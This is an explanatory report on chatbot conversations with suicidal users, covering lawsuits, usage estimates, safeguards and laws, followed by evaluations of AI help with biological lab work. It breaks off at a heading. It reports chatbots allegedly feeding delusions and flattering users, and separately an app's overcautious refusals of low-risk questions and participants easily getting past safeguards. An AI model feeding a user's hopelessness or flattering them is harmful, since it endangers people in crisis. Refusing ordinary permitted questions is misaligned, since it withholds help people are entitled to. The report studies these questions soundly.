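The Gavalas case looks most like a system pursuing its own aim, because Gemini allegedly gave him instructions, invented reasons for them and deflected his doubts. But a model continuing a spy thriller will also produce missions, pursuers and a reason to keep going, and by the family's account the conversation was already well into one. The family's lawyers claim that Google built Gemini to "treat user distress as a storytelling opportunity", and even they don't claim that it wanted him dead.

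No public record shows a chatbot trying to bring about a user's death, or reasoning that isolating a user would serve some other goal. A transcript alone could hardly show either, so the evidence would have to come from the companies' files, including any internal tests of whether dependent users stayed longer. Lawsuits can force companies to disclose such files, which is one reason the cases matter to researchers as well as to the families. If the files showed that training had rewarded long or intimate conversations, that would be evidence that harm was a side effect of pursuing engagement, but not that any person or system had aimed at a death.

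### How many users show signs of suicidal planning

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's active users in a given week have conversations containing "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people a week.

OpenAI made the estimate by analysing its users' conversations. It called the analysis initial and warned that, because such conversations are rare, small changes in method can change the figure a lot. If its detection wrongly flagged 1 in every 1,000 users who show no such signs, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be false positives. The estimate probably also misses people, because it counts only explicit signs and so leaves out users who merely hint or say nothing. Outsiders can't check for either kind of error because OpenAI hasn't published the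 conversations.

Hindustan Times attributes a later figure of 1.35 million to a calculation by the broadcaster NPR. The calculation applies the same 0.15 per cent to 900 million users, so the higher figure reflects ChatGPT's growth, not a new measurement. If the rate hasn't changed, 1.2 billion weekly users would mean 1.8 million people a week.

If ChatGPT responded badly to 1 per cent of the people in OpenAI's original estimate, 12,000 people a week would have at least one bad conversation at a time when they may be planning suicide. That would be 624,000 cases a year, with some people counted in more than one week. In the Singapore simulations, GPT-5.5 gave five or more harmful responses in 10 per cent of the conversations with users who had a plan. At that rate the weekly number would be 120,000, but this is probably too high for real conversations because the simulations were designed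 to be difficult and were scored strictly.

### Expected deaths without any effect

The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about 9 in every 100,000. If 1.2 billion people use chatbots every week and die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, the expected number of deaths among them is

1,200,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 108,000 a year,

or about 300 a day, **even if chatbots have no effect on anyone**. The true number could easily be half or double that, since chatbot users differ from the world population in age, income and country.

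Many of these people will have left conversations behind. If only 1 per cent of them had talked to a chatbot about suicide, their deaths would leave more than 1,000 such transcripts a year. A few dozen lawsuits could therefore arise even if chatbots caused no deaths. Chatbots could also be causing thousands, since most families never look at the logs and few of those who do will sue.

Lawsuits also show only the harm chatbots do, because nobody sues when a chatbot persuades a relative to call a crisis line. In the hypothetical example below, chatbots give harmful replies to 100,000 people in crisis and helpful replies to a million.

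| People in crisis | Deaths without chatbots | Deaths with chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 who get harmful replies | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 who get helpful replies | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Total | 11,000 | 11,000 |

The net effect is zero. But chatbots are responsible for 2,000 of the 3,000 deaths in the first group, and those are the deaths that might lead to lawsuits. The lawsuits would be the same if the helpful replies had saved nobody, for a net effect of 2,000 extra deaths, or if they had saved 4,000 people, for a net effect of 2,000 lives saved. The number of lawsuits therefore can't show whether chatbots cause more deaths than they prevent.

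The cases matter even if the overall effect is good, because a company that can identify the 100,000 can try to stop the harmful replies and keep the helpful ones.

### Causation in a single death

In the example, two-thirds of the deaths in the first group would not have happened without the chatbot. In general, this share is (R − 1)/R, where R is the factor by which harmful replies multiply the risk. A court that requires proof that the chatbot more likely than not caused a death would therefore want R above 2. Nobody knows R for chatbots, but a transcript can still help because it contains details about one person that an average leaves out.

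The most useful evidence of a chatbot's influence is a change of mind during the conversation. Suppose a woman writes that she will tell her brother everything tomorrow, the chatbot replies that he will only think less of her, and she answers that she won't tell him after all. Those three messages are better evidence than 100 pages of bleak conversation because they show that her intention changed after the reply. The alleged exchange about Adam Raine's wish to be found is of this kind. It also helps to know whether the chatbot was the first to raise suicide, or whether the person acted on something that only the chatbot had told him.

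Nearly everyone who expresses suicidal intent to a chatbot is still alive a week later. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users show signs of such intent each week. At the world rate, about 1,400 of the 800 million would have died by suicide in an average week in 2025. Even if all of them had told ChatGPT of a plan that week, they would be only about 1 in 870 of the 1.2 million. Earlier suicidal thoughts greatly raise a person's risk but come nowhere near making death certain, so they can't by themselves show that the person would have died whatever the chatbot said.

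A transcript also omits most of what happened in a person's life, including events at school that day, what the person read elsewhere, and whether what he told the chatbot was true. One transcript can also raise more than one question about causation. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions, and their estates sued separately. In April 2026 a federal judge let both suits continue, partly because ChatGPT's role in causing the mother's death is not necessarily the same as its role in causing the son's, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

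Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, so others are not liable for it, with some exceptions. A chatbot could therefore be a cause of a death without its maker being liable.

### People whom chatbots helped, and a study that could settle the question

Much less is known about the people in the second row of the table. The best-known evidence is a 2024 survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford of 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them, about 3 per cent, reported that it had halted their suicidal thinking. That many reports from a fairly small sample are hard to dismiss. But these users had stayed with the app, the survey had no comparison group, and people can't really know what they would have done without it. A family who feel sure that a chatbot caused a death can't really know what would have happened without it either.

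A randomised staged rollout, linked to death records, could show whether a particular chatbot design causes or prevents deaths. Companies already release new versions gradually, so OpenAI could choose at random which users get a stronger safeguard first. An independent body could then match both groups against death and hospital records without passing names back to the company. Nobody would receive a chatbot designed to be worse than the existing one, so the trial would avoid the ethical objection to testing harmful persuasion on people in crisis.

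A trial that counted suicides would need about 17 million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 9 to 8.1 per 100,000 over a year. If hospital visits for self-harm are 20 times as common as suicides, a trial that counted those visits could detect the same proportional fall with about 830,000 people in each group. Few medical trials could recruit 17 million people, but that is less than 2 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users. It would be harder to protect users' privacy, get records from many countries and persuade a company to run a study that might show its product kills people.

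Such a trial compares two versions of a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would be better off with no chatbot. To test that, researchers could pay randomly chosen volunteers to stop using chatbots for some weeks, as economists have done with Facebook, and regularly ask all the volunteers about suicidal thoughts. They would need to watch closely for people who got worse, because a chatbot may be the only thing some volunteers talk to at night.

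## Safeguards against encouraging suicide

Suppose a woman writes to ChatGPT that she has sorted out her papers, found a home for her cat and doesn't have to dread Monday any more. She never mentions suicide. Up to five layers of safeguards could help her: the model's trained reply, a classifier that reads the conversation, a crisis notice or a switch to another model, a human reviewer, and a message to someone who knows her. A later layer can catch what an earlier one missed, unless they all miss the same kind of message. Several of them could easily miss a hint like hers.

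### The model's reply

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots treat suicidal users, using a definition of a safe reply that practising clinicians helped to develop. The chatbot should notice possible risk, ask about it, guide the user toward human help, be supportive, and be honest about the limits of an AI. Asking matters because the right next step depends on the answer. A helpline number would baffle the woman if she has just left a job she hated, but if she plans to die on Sunday, she needs to talk to a person now.

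The reply a model is trained to give is the only safeguard present in every app that uses the model. Many companies build apps on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and those apps may have no crisis notice or reviewers. The main weakness of this safeguard is that the model's replies can drift from its training over long conversations.

Anthropic trains Claude with reinforcement learning, basing the rewards partly on people's ratings and partly on its own idea of Claude's character. It also shapes Claude's replies with a system prompt, the instructions Claude receives before every conversation on Claude.ai. A company can change a system prompt much faster than it can retrain a model. In June 2026 Anthropic reported "some regressions" in how Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm. It fixed most of the problem by updating the Claude.ai system prompt,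 and left the retraining for future models. Because that prompt applies only to Anthropic's own app, another company's app built on Fable 5 would not have received the fix automatically.

### How clinicians' advice becomes training data

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the fullest public account of this training. OpenAI first wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations and asked outside experts to review the guides. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners then contributed over several months, some by writing ideal replies to prompts and others by rating the safety of replies from different models.

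OpenAI doesn't explain how it used each contribution in training. With standard methods, a model can learn to imitate an ideal reply, and clinicians' ratings can help determine the reward in reinforcement learning. If a clinician answers the message about Monday by asking directly whether the woman is thinking of suicide, training on that reply makes the model more likely to ask directly after similar hints.

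OpenAI also used the guides to test its models. An automated grader checked their replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The October 2025 version of GPT-5 complied with the guide in 91 per cent of cases, and the August version in 77 per cent. Failures therefore fell by 61 per cent, close to the 65 per cent fall that OpenAI estimates for real conversations. When clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on 630 answers, they found 52 per cent fewer undesired ones.

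All of these figures come from OpenAI, which used its own guides to decide what counts as a failure. The system card (safety report) for OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.1, allows a partial check because it gives scores for ChatGPT's default model before and after the October update on a different set of hard conversations.

| Test | August 2025 | October 2025 | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm: intent | 89.3% | 89.3% | none |
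| Self-harm: instructions | 85.8% | 94.3% | 60% |
| Mental health | 25.1% | 94.4% | 93% |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 98.6% | 96% |

The model got much better at withholding instructions, but showed no improvement in conversations about a user's intent to self-harm. This doesn't contradict the 65 per cent, because the scores in the table measure only whether the model gave a reply that OpenAI would disallow. A reply could become warmer or more direct without changing that score. The two largest gains were on tests that OpenAI created for this update, so they are the most likely to reflect training aimed at the test. Morrin (2026) argues more generally in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that a fixed set of prompts becomes less useful for assessing a model once developers have trained on those prompts.

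The clinicians also disagreed with one another. Pairs of them reached the same verdict on a reply in 71 to 77 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses. A 91 per cent score is therefore better evidence that the model follows OpenAI's guide than that a typical clinician would approve of its replies. Asking for one broad judgement may cause part of the disagreement. Belli and colleagues split the judgement into as many as 35 narrow questions, mostly yes-or-no, and their clinicians' agreement reached 0.77 even after correction for chance.

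### Classifiers, crisis notices and a change of model

A classifier can detect a crisis that the model writing the replies misses. Anthropic described such a system for Claude.ai in December 2025. A small model scans active conversations for possible suicidal thoughts, and when it finds them, a banner offers a helpline, a chat with a trained professional or other local help. The contacts come from ThroughLine, which maintains a checked list of services in more than 170 countries. This should prevent mistakes like Grok's when it gave American numbers to a simulated girl in Singapore.

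A banner does not change what Claude says. If Claude has started to agree that the woman's life is pointless, she sees a helpline number alongside more of the same agreement. Anthropic does not report how many people use the links.

Since autumn 2025, OpenAI has also moved some sensitive conversations from other models to ones it considers safer, as well as showing crisis lines and suggesting breaks in long sessions. The replacement model's input still includes the earlier replies, and the tests with real chat histories suggest that a long history of agreement makes a good reply less likely.

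A system that reads only tonight's conversation also misses what the woman wrote last week. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes, called safety summaries, that are meant to fix this. A separate model writes a note when a conversation contains signs of serious danger, and ChatGPT can use it in later conversations. If last week's note records that she spoke of wanting to die, ChatGPT can treat her remark about the cat as a possible warning sign. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says that it doesn't use them to personalise ordinary replies.

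In OpenAI's own tests, safe replies about suicide and self-harm improved by 50 per cent within long conversations and by 39 per cent across separate ones. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 60 to 90 per cent safe replies or from 20 to 30. The notes contain some errors, scoring an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. A false note could make the model treat a user as suicidal over several conversations, and the user might not know why.

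### Reviewers, parents and trusted contacts

Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their accounts to a teenager's ChatGPT account and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. In May 2026, the company added a similar feature for adults. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user can name one adult, who has a week to accept the invitation. If the monitoring system later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the case. If they agree, the contact receives a short message that says self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks them to check in, without including any of the chat.

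OpenAI aims to complete each review within an hour. Although that is fast for a company, it is too slow for the alert to replace a crisis line when somebody is in immediate danger. The alert also doesn't help anyone who hasn't set it up. Some of the people most in need of help have nobody to name as a contact, and someone already planning suicide has little reason to name one and may remove a contact she chose earlier. Parental alerts likewise reach only families that have linked their accounts.

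Human review is hard to extend to everyone. An estimated 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning. If 1 per cent of them had a trusted contact, and each review took ten minutes, OpenAI would need about 50 full-time reviewers. Reviewing all 1.2 million would take about 5,000.

### What the companies report about their newest models

OpenAI publishes a self-harm score for each new model, based on difficult conversations from real use. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 84.4 per cent at first, 87.5 per cent after an update in May 2026 and 93.7 per cent after another in June. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a more capable model, scored 93.4 per cent. OpenAI chose cases that its earlier models handled badly, so a score of 93 per cent doesn't mean that ChatGPT fails 7 per cent of people in crisis.

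OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra performed as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety evaluation. It improved significantly on conversations in which no single message reveals the danger, like the one about Monday. It also did better on self-harm conversations with users under 18 and refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI ran the main tests without its other safeguards, so the results are a fair measure of the model's trained replies alone.

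Anthropic's results vary with the difficulty of the test. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 per cent of single messages that showed clear risk, but to 86 per cent of scenarios that unfolded over several messages. Anthropic also had newer models continue real conversations with older ones, some of which had gone badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91 per cent of these, and the earlier Opus 4.1 in 36 per cent.

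The models did much worse on a similar test for flattery. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10 per cent of conversations, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37 per cent. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus. The reluctance to push back that makes a chatbot pleasant to talk to may also make it slow to disagree with a suicidal user's hopelessness.

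Progress since then has been uneven. Besides the regressions in Fable 5, Anthropic found in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 sometimes gave longer and more detailed answers than desirable in conversations about reducing harm. That finding concerns harmful requests in general, so it is only weak evidence of how the model treats people in crisis.

Outside tests help, but they can disagree sharply. Mpathic's tests included 300 role-plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 messages long, and the company singled out GPT-5.2 for consistently avoiding harmful responses, according to Axios. *Beyond Simulations*, the study that included the mental-health app Ash, classed 29 per cent of the same model's replies as harmful. That study counted any information that could enable self-harm as harmful, and its prompts requested such information directly. Both groups have commercial interests, since AI laboratories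 pay Mpathic for advice and most of the study's authors work for the company that makes Ash.

### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* also contains the best public evidence on how several layers work together with real users. Slingshot AI trained the model behind its chatbot, Ash, on anonymised psychotherapy data and on examples marked by experts. A separate classifier checks users' messages in two stages. The first flags any message that might concern suicide or self-harm, and the second, a slower language model, checks the flagged messages. If the second stage confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis contacts and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

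The researchers sampled 20,000 conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December, all from users who had agreed to research use. A model judge evaluated each conversation four times and flagged 800, of which the classifier had already caught 456. Clinical psychologists read the rest, which the study reports as 343 rather than 344, and found real risk in 80. Ash's conversational model had given crisis contacts in 77 of the 80 without prompting from the classifier. The other three concerned self-harm without suicidal intent, and in one of them the only clue was an ambiguous abbreviation in the last message.

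The study reports a failure rate of 0.38 per cent, or 3 out of 800 conversations. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of these, so a better denominator is at most 536, which gives about 0.56 per cent. The classifier alone would have missed 80 of the 536, or 15 per cent, even if all 456 conversations it caught contained real risk. This is good evidence for having a second layer that analyses the conversation differently. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for suicidal feelings, which the classifier missed and the conversational model recognised.

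The true failure rate could be higher, because no psychologist read the 19,200 conversations that the judge did not flag. If 1 in 1,000 of these contained a sign of danger that the judge missed, there would be 19 more cases on top of the three. The audit also counts a conversation as a success if the user received crisis contacts, whatever else the chatbot said. Many of Grok's worst conversations with simulated users would count as successes by that measure.

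On the test prompts about suicide and self-harm, 0.4 per cent of Ash's first replies were harmful, rising to 10 per cent after a follow-up message designed to weaken its caution. These rates are far higher than the audit's 3 missed conversations in 20,000, and the researchers conclude that simulated tests can misestimate real performance. But the tests measured harmful replies and the audit measured missing crisis contacts, so the rates aren't directly comparable. The tests also used deliberately provocative prompts and ran the model without its classifier.

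Ash's caution also had a drawback. In another test, Ash directly answered only 5 per cent of the questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, such as requests for national statistics. The three GPT-5 models answered all of them. The audit didn't measure how often Ash mistakes ordinary sadness for an emergency.

Four of the six authors work at Slingshot AI, which had an interest in the result. That doesn't make the counts wrong, and few other companies have disclosed this much. An independent team should repeat the audit on ChatGPT or Character.AI, whose users haven't chosen an app designed for mental health.

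### Ending the conversation or staying

Ending a conversation about suicide guarantees that the chatbot won't say anything worse, which is a serious advantage because long conversations can weaken a model's safeguards. Adam Raine's parents complain that OpenAI removed a rule of this kind before their son's death. Microsoft limited the length of sessions with its Bing chatbot in 2023 after long conversations went wrong.

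Morrin objects that a sudden refusal resembles a psychotherapist walking out of the room. Patients whose therapy ends early tend to do worse, though this may be partly because patients who are already getting worse are more likely to leave. An unplanned disconnection from a crisis line can also interrupt a caller who was calming down. Morrin accepts that none of this proves that any particular chatbot rule is harmful.

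In an interview for *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025), the psychologist Ursula Whiteside proposes a reasonable middle course. The chatbot would always refuse to give information about methods, but would keep talking to a person in acute danger for the next ten minutes while connecting them to a crisis line. During the call, it could suggest ways to lower their stress. Whiteside wants AI companies to help pay for crisis services so that a human is ready to take over. If the chatbot has begun to make things worse, moving the user to another model seems better than leaving them alone, though no trial has compared the two.

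### Privacy and alerts

Alerts are appealing because they can tell families about a danger they might not know about. This matters in a case like that of Adam Raine, whose parents say he wanted his family to discover his plan. OpenAI also cites expert guidance that social connection is one of the most important protections against suicide.

But some people confide in a chatbot because it won't tell anyone. If they expect an alert, they may say nothing or move to a program with no safeguards. An alert could also reach a violent partner or a parent who is part of the problem. The detection system will also flag some people who are in no danger, and *Beyond Simulations* lists unnecessary hospital admission among the harms that false alarms cause in clinical care. The suicide-prevention experts whom Whiteside works with urged AI companies to avoid responses that rely on force or detention.

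Letting adults choose a contact in advance and keeping the transcript private answers most of these objections, but it leaves out most of the people at risk. Alerting a parent without the child's agreement is easier to justify, especially for younger teenagers, but reviewers would need another adult to contact when the parent is the danger.

### Dark fiction

An AI that refused all writing about suicide couldn't help novelists and memoirists who write about it, but users can also disguise a real request as fiction, as OpenAI says happened in Adam Raine's case.

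Claude.ai's classifier flags stories centred on suicide as well as direct statements, but it responds with a banner that a novelist can ignore. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse only the unsafe part of a request when possible. Both approaches are better than refusing the whole subject. A story rarely needs an accurate account of a suicide method, so a chatbot can leave it out for every writer without judging who is telling the truth. A request for a farewell letter is harder to handle, because the letter itself may be part of a real plan. The chatbot then has to consider what the user said earlier, and newer models still often fail to do this.

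### Age checks

Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be at least 18, but it mainly relies on them to say so. Its classifiers flag people who mention being younger, and it closes accounts that it confirms belong to minors. OpenAI allows teenagers to use its chatbot but applies stricter rules to anyone it knows or predicts to be under 18, including a ban on romantic role-play and on presenting the chatbot as a substitute for real relationships. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

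A reliable age check would need an identity document or a scan of the user's face. Many adults would reasonably hesitate to link either to a record of their most distressing conversations, and a leak could do lasting damage. The check might also cut off a teenager with no safe adult at home from the only place where he talks about his distress. Guessing age from behaviour avoids collecting documents from everyone, but it wrongly restricts some adults and misses some children.

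Whiteside's group welcomed OpenAI's parental controls and age prediction but called them "not nearly enough". One reason to agree is that even a perfect age check would have given no extra protection to adults such as Jonathan Gavalas and Austin Gordon.

### The laws in force

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Companies must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours in a long one, that they aren't talking to a human. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that breaks the law. The governor wrote to AI companion companies that November to remind them of these requirements.

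California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars a companion chatbot from talking to users unless its operator has published a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. Every three hours, companies must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement doesn't depend on the state. Neither state had announced a penalty under its new law by early 2026.

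Referral is the easiest of these duties to meet and check. But if Adam Raine's parents are right, a chatbot can refer a user to help many times and still make a crisis worse. California's duty to prevent harmful content addresses that risk better, but it will be much harder to enforce because someone has to judge whole conversations. Some companies may not meet even the referral duty. In the Singapore tests, which ran while both laws were in force, companion apps rarely directed users to crisis help before the user had a plan. The simulated users weren't in America, so this doesn't prove a violation, but a state investigator could repeat the test cheaply.

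China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 went further than the American laws. It would have required a human to take over when a user explicitly threatened suicide, and the company to contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and for a guardian's consent before a minor used an emotional companion. These provisions may have changed in the final rules, and it is unclear how companies would staff such takeovers. The rules affected products before any penalty was reported. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their custom human-like agents.

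The European Union's ban on manipulative AI has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban can apply to harmful effects even if harm wasn't the objective, but the AI must use techniques that are subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". That would be hard to prove if a chatbot had gradually come to agree with a user. A separate ban on exploiting vulnerability doesn't require purposeful manipulation. It covers only vulnerability due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances, so it fits a case about a 15-year-old better than one about an adult in a sudden crisis. No regulator had announced a fine under either ban by early 2026.

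American authorities have so far relied more on older laws. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in 2025 and asked seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, about the safety of children and teenagers. Axios reports that Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI, alleging that some of its characters posed as licensed medical professionals. The states' 2026 suits against OpenAI likewise rest on claims that it misled the public.

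## Tests and trials of AI help with biological work

Researchers measure how much AI could help someone make a biological weapon by using harmless tasks that resemble the real work to varying degrees. Written exams resemble it least, computer tasks done by people with AI or by agents alone come closer, and laboratory work comes closest. So far, AI has appeared most capable on the tests that least resemble the real work. The best models beat virologists on exams, but in the largest laboratory trial, novices with AI did about as well as novices without it. That trial used models from mid-2025 and was too small to reliably detect anything but a very large effect.

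### Written exams

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical virology lab work, such as why an experiment failed. Many require knowledge that people normally gain by working in a lab, and some include images. The test covers methods useful for both medicine and weapons, but leaves out clearly hazardous material. A high score therefore shows that a model could help with virology, but doesn't show that it can explain how to make a weapon.

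In the usual format, an answer counts only if it marks every true statement in a list and no false ones, so even specialists get low scores. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 74 per cent of the time will get the whole question right only about 22 per cent of the time (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22).

*AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, a post by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports that virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on its virology test, answering questions chosen to match their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8 per cent on the full test and beat 94 per cent of the virologists on the questions they had answered. A year later, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0 per cent and beat every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already beaten every expert too.

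The exam gives the model a clear description of the problem written by an expert. A novice whose cells are dying may not know which details matter and may not notice if the model's advice is wrong.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave exams like this to people, not just to a model. Ten participants without science backgrounds answered questions over two months, alternating between the internet only and the internet plus AI. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer computing task each, with or without AI. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

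On VCT, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet alone and 27.7 per cent with AI. On a similar test about especially worrying human pathogens, the scores were 10.4 and 41.3 per cent. Novices with AI beat the experts' average on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. On the fourth, a test of general molecular biology, experts scored 32.5 per cent and novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent.

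Overall, the study reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be one too. The odds of a correct answer are p/(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that are correct. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, a factor of about 3.4. The odds rose from 0.05/0.95 to 0.17/0.83, a factor of about 3.9, and rounding could explain the difference from 4.16. The "fourfold" figure therefore somewhat overstates the improvement in accuracy. It also doesn't show that novices with AI still got more than 80 per cent of the answers wrong.

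All-or-nothing scoring also makes the ratio look larger. The rise on VCT from 5.1 to 27.7 per cent is more than fivefold, but if every question had five independent statements, novices would only need to go from judging 55 per cent of statements correctly to 77 per cent, a 1.4-fold gain. All-or-nothing scoring is appropriate if one error would ruin months of an attacker's work, but the smaller gain may be a better guide if he can spot the error and try again.

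The improvement is probably real, because novices with AI also did better when the researchers gave credit for partly correct answers. The comparison with experts is weaker, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices may have had longer. The results on the written tests also depend heavily on ten people, who knew when they had AI and earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. Some may have given up early on questions that seemed too hard without AI.

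On most of the tests, the models alone did better than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, for example, the models alone scored 49.2 per cent, nearly twice as much as the novices with AI. People who learn to use the models better, or trust them more, could therefore gain more than these participants did. Safeguards seem to have hindered the participants very little, since 89.6 per cent of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

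The advantage disappeared on one long virology task, where novices scored 58.2 per cent without AI and 53.4 per cent with it. The researchers suspect AI made no difference because they had given every participant the main scientific paper on the subject. If so, much of AI's value to a novice may lie in finding the right information. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this is only weak evidence.

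### Agents that use biological design tools

Biologists use specialised software to predict what a change to a protein will do, or to design new proteins. These tools help researchers develop vaccines and drugs, but some could help someone design a more dangerous pathogen. They are usually hard to operate without training, which has limited their misuse. An AI agent that can choose a tool, install it, prepare the data and correct its own errors might remove that obstacle.

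In the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models released between February and April 2026. Four were proprietary (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3) and three were open-weight models from China (DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6). The researchers first asked agents running on these models to pick a suitable tool for a job. Thirty-two questions described a function in general terms, and 29 described a biological goal that carried some risk.

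Six of the seven models scored above 80 per cent on the general questions when they could choose from a list of 53 tools. Opus 4.7 scored lower, partly because it refused some questions or a filter blocked them. All the models did worse on the risky scenarios, even with those refusals and blocks excluded. But the scenarios used different questions from the general ones, so they may simply have been harder.

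In the second part, the agents had to use two design tools. Each agent received a tool's code and had ten attempts at each version of a task. The open-weight models and some of the proprietary ones often succeeded with the first tool. Many failures came from a single slip, such as a small calculation error. The researchers think that a person who checked the agent's work and asked questions could have caught many of these slips, even without knowing the tool. Giving the agents more biological background did not reliably improve their results. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 couldn't be fairly compared with the others on this task, because refusals and filters stopped them completely when the task involved a virus on the US government's list of dangerous biological agents.

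This is good evidence that agents can take over some of the computing work that used to need a specialist, but much weaker evidence about weapons. With the first tool, the agents only had to reproduce published calculations. With the second, the researchers checked whether the agents ran the tool sensibly, but not whether the proteins it designed would work. A person would still have to make and test any design in a laboratory.

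SecureBio's own agent tests produced similar results. GPT-5.5 beat the typical human expert on three tasks that combined biology with programming, one of which involved writing instructions for a laboratory robot. On a separate set of protein-design tasks, it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability. Newer models are also good at ordinary biological data analysis. By November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had scored 81 per cent on Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) and GPT-6 Astra 79 per cent, though this benchmark doesn't test misuse.

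*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a July brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two ways agents could help attackers. They could let people with less training use existing tools. They could also help experts cause greater harm by designing things that would otherwise be impractical, because an agent can combine several tools and try many designs. The brief also mentions cloud laboratories, which run experiments that customers order online. An agent that could use one might need less human help with the practical work.

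The brief collects expert opinion and reports no new experiments. It relies on RAND's test for its claim that agents can already choose and operate tools. There is much less evidence that agents increase the maximum possible harm, which a test of basic operation can't show. But the brief makes a reasonable case for testing agents and design tools together, since each might look safe when tested alone.

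### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). The researchers, most of whom work at the research nonprofit Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers turned off.

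All participants first had four hours of training in using AI. They then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory but almost no instructions, and had to work out which method to follow and which materials to use from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as many times as they liked, and the scientists who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

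The researchers chose five tasks that resemble parts of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using only low-risk materials. The main outcome, which they had registered before the trial began, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a low-risk virus. Active Site gives these success rates for the individual tasks:

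| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a low-risk virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

On the main outcome, 5 of the 76 participants without AI succeeded, compared with 4 of the 77 with it. AI may have helped with growing cells, where the group with AI succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates on this task fell just short of statistical significance overall, but was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, participants with AI were also more likely to succeed. With more time, that extra progress might have led to more successes.

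### Why the trial leaves the question open

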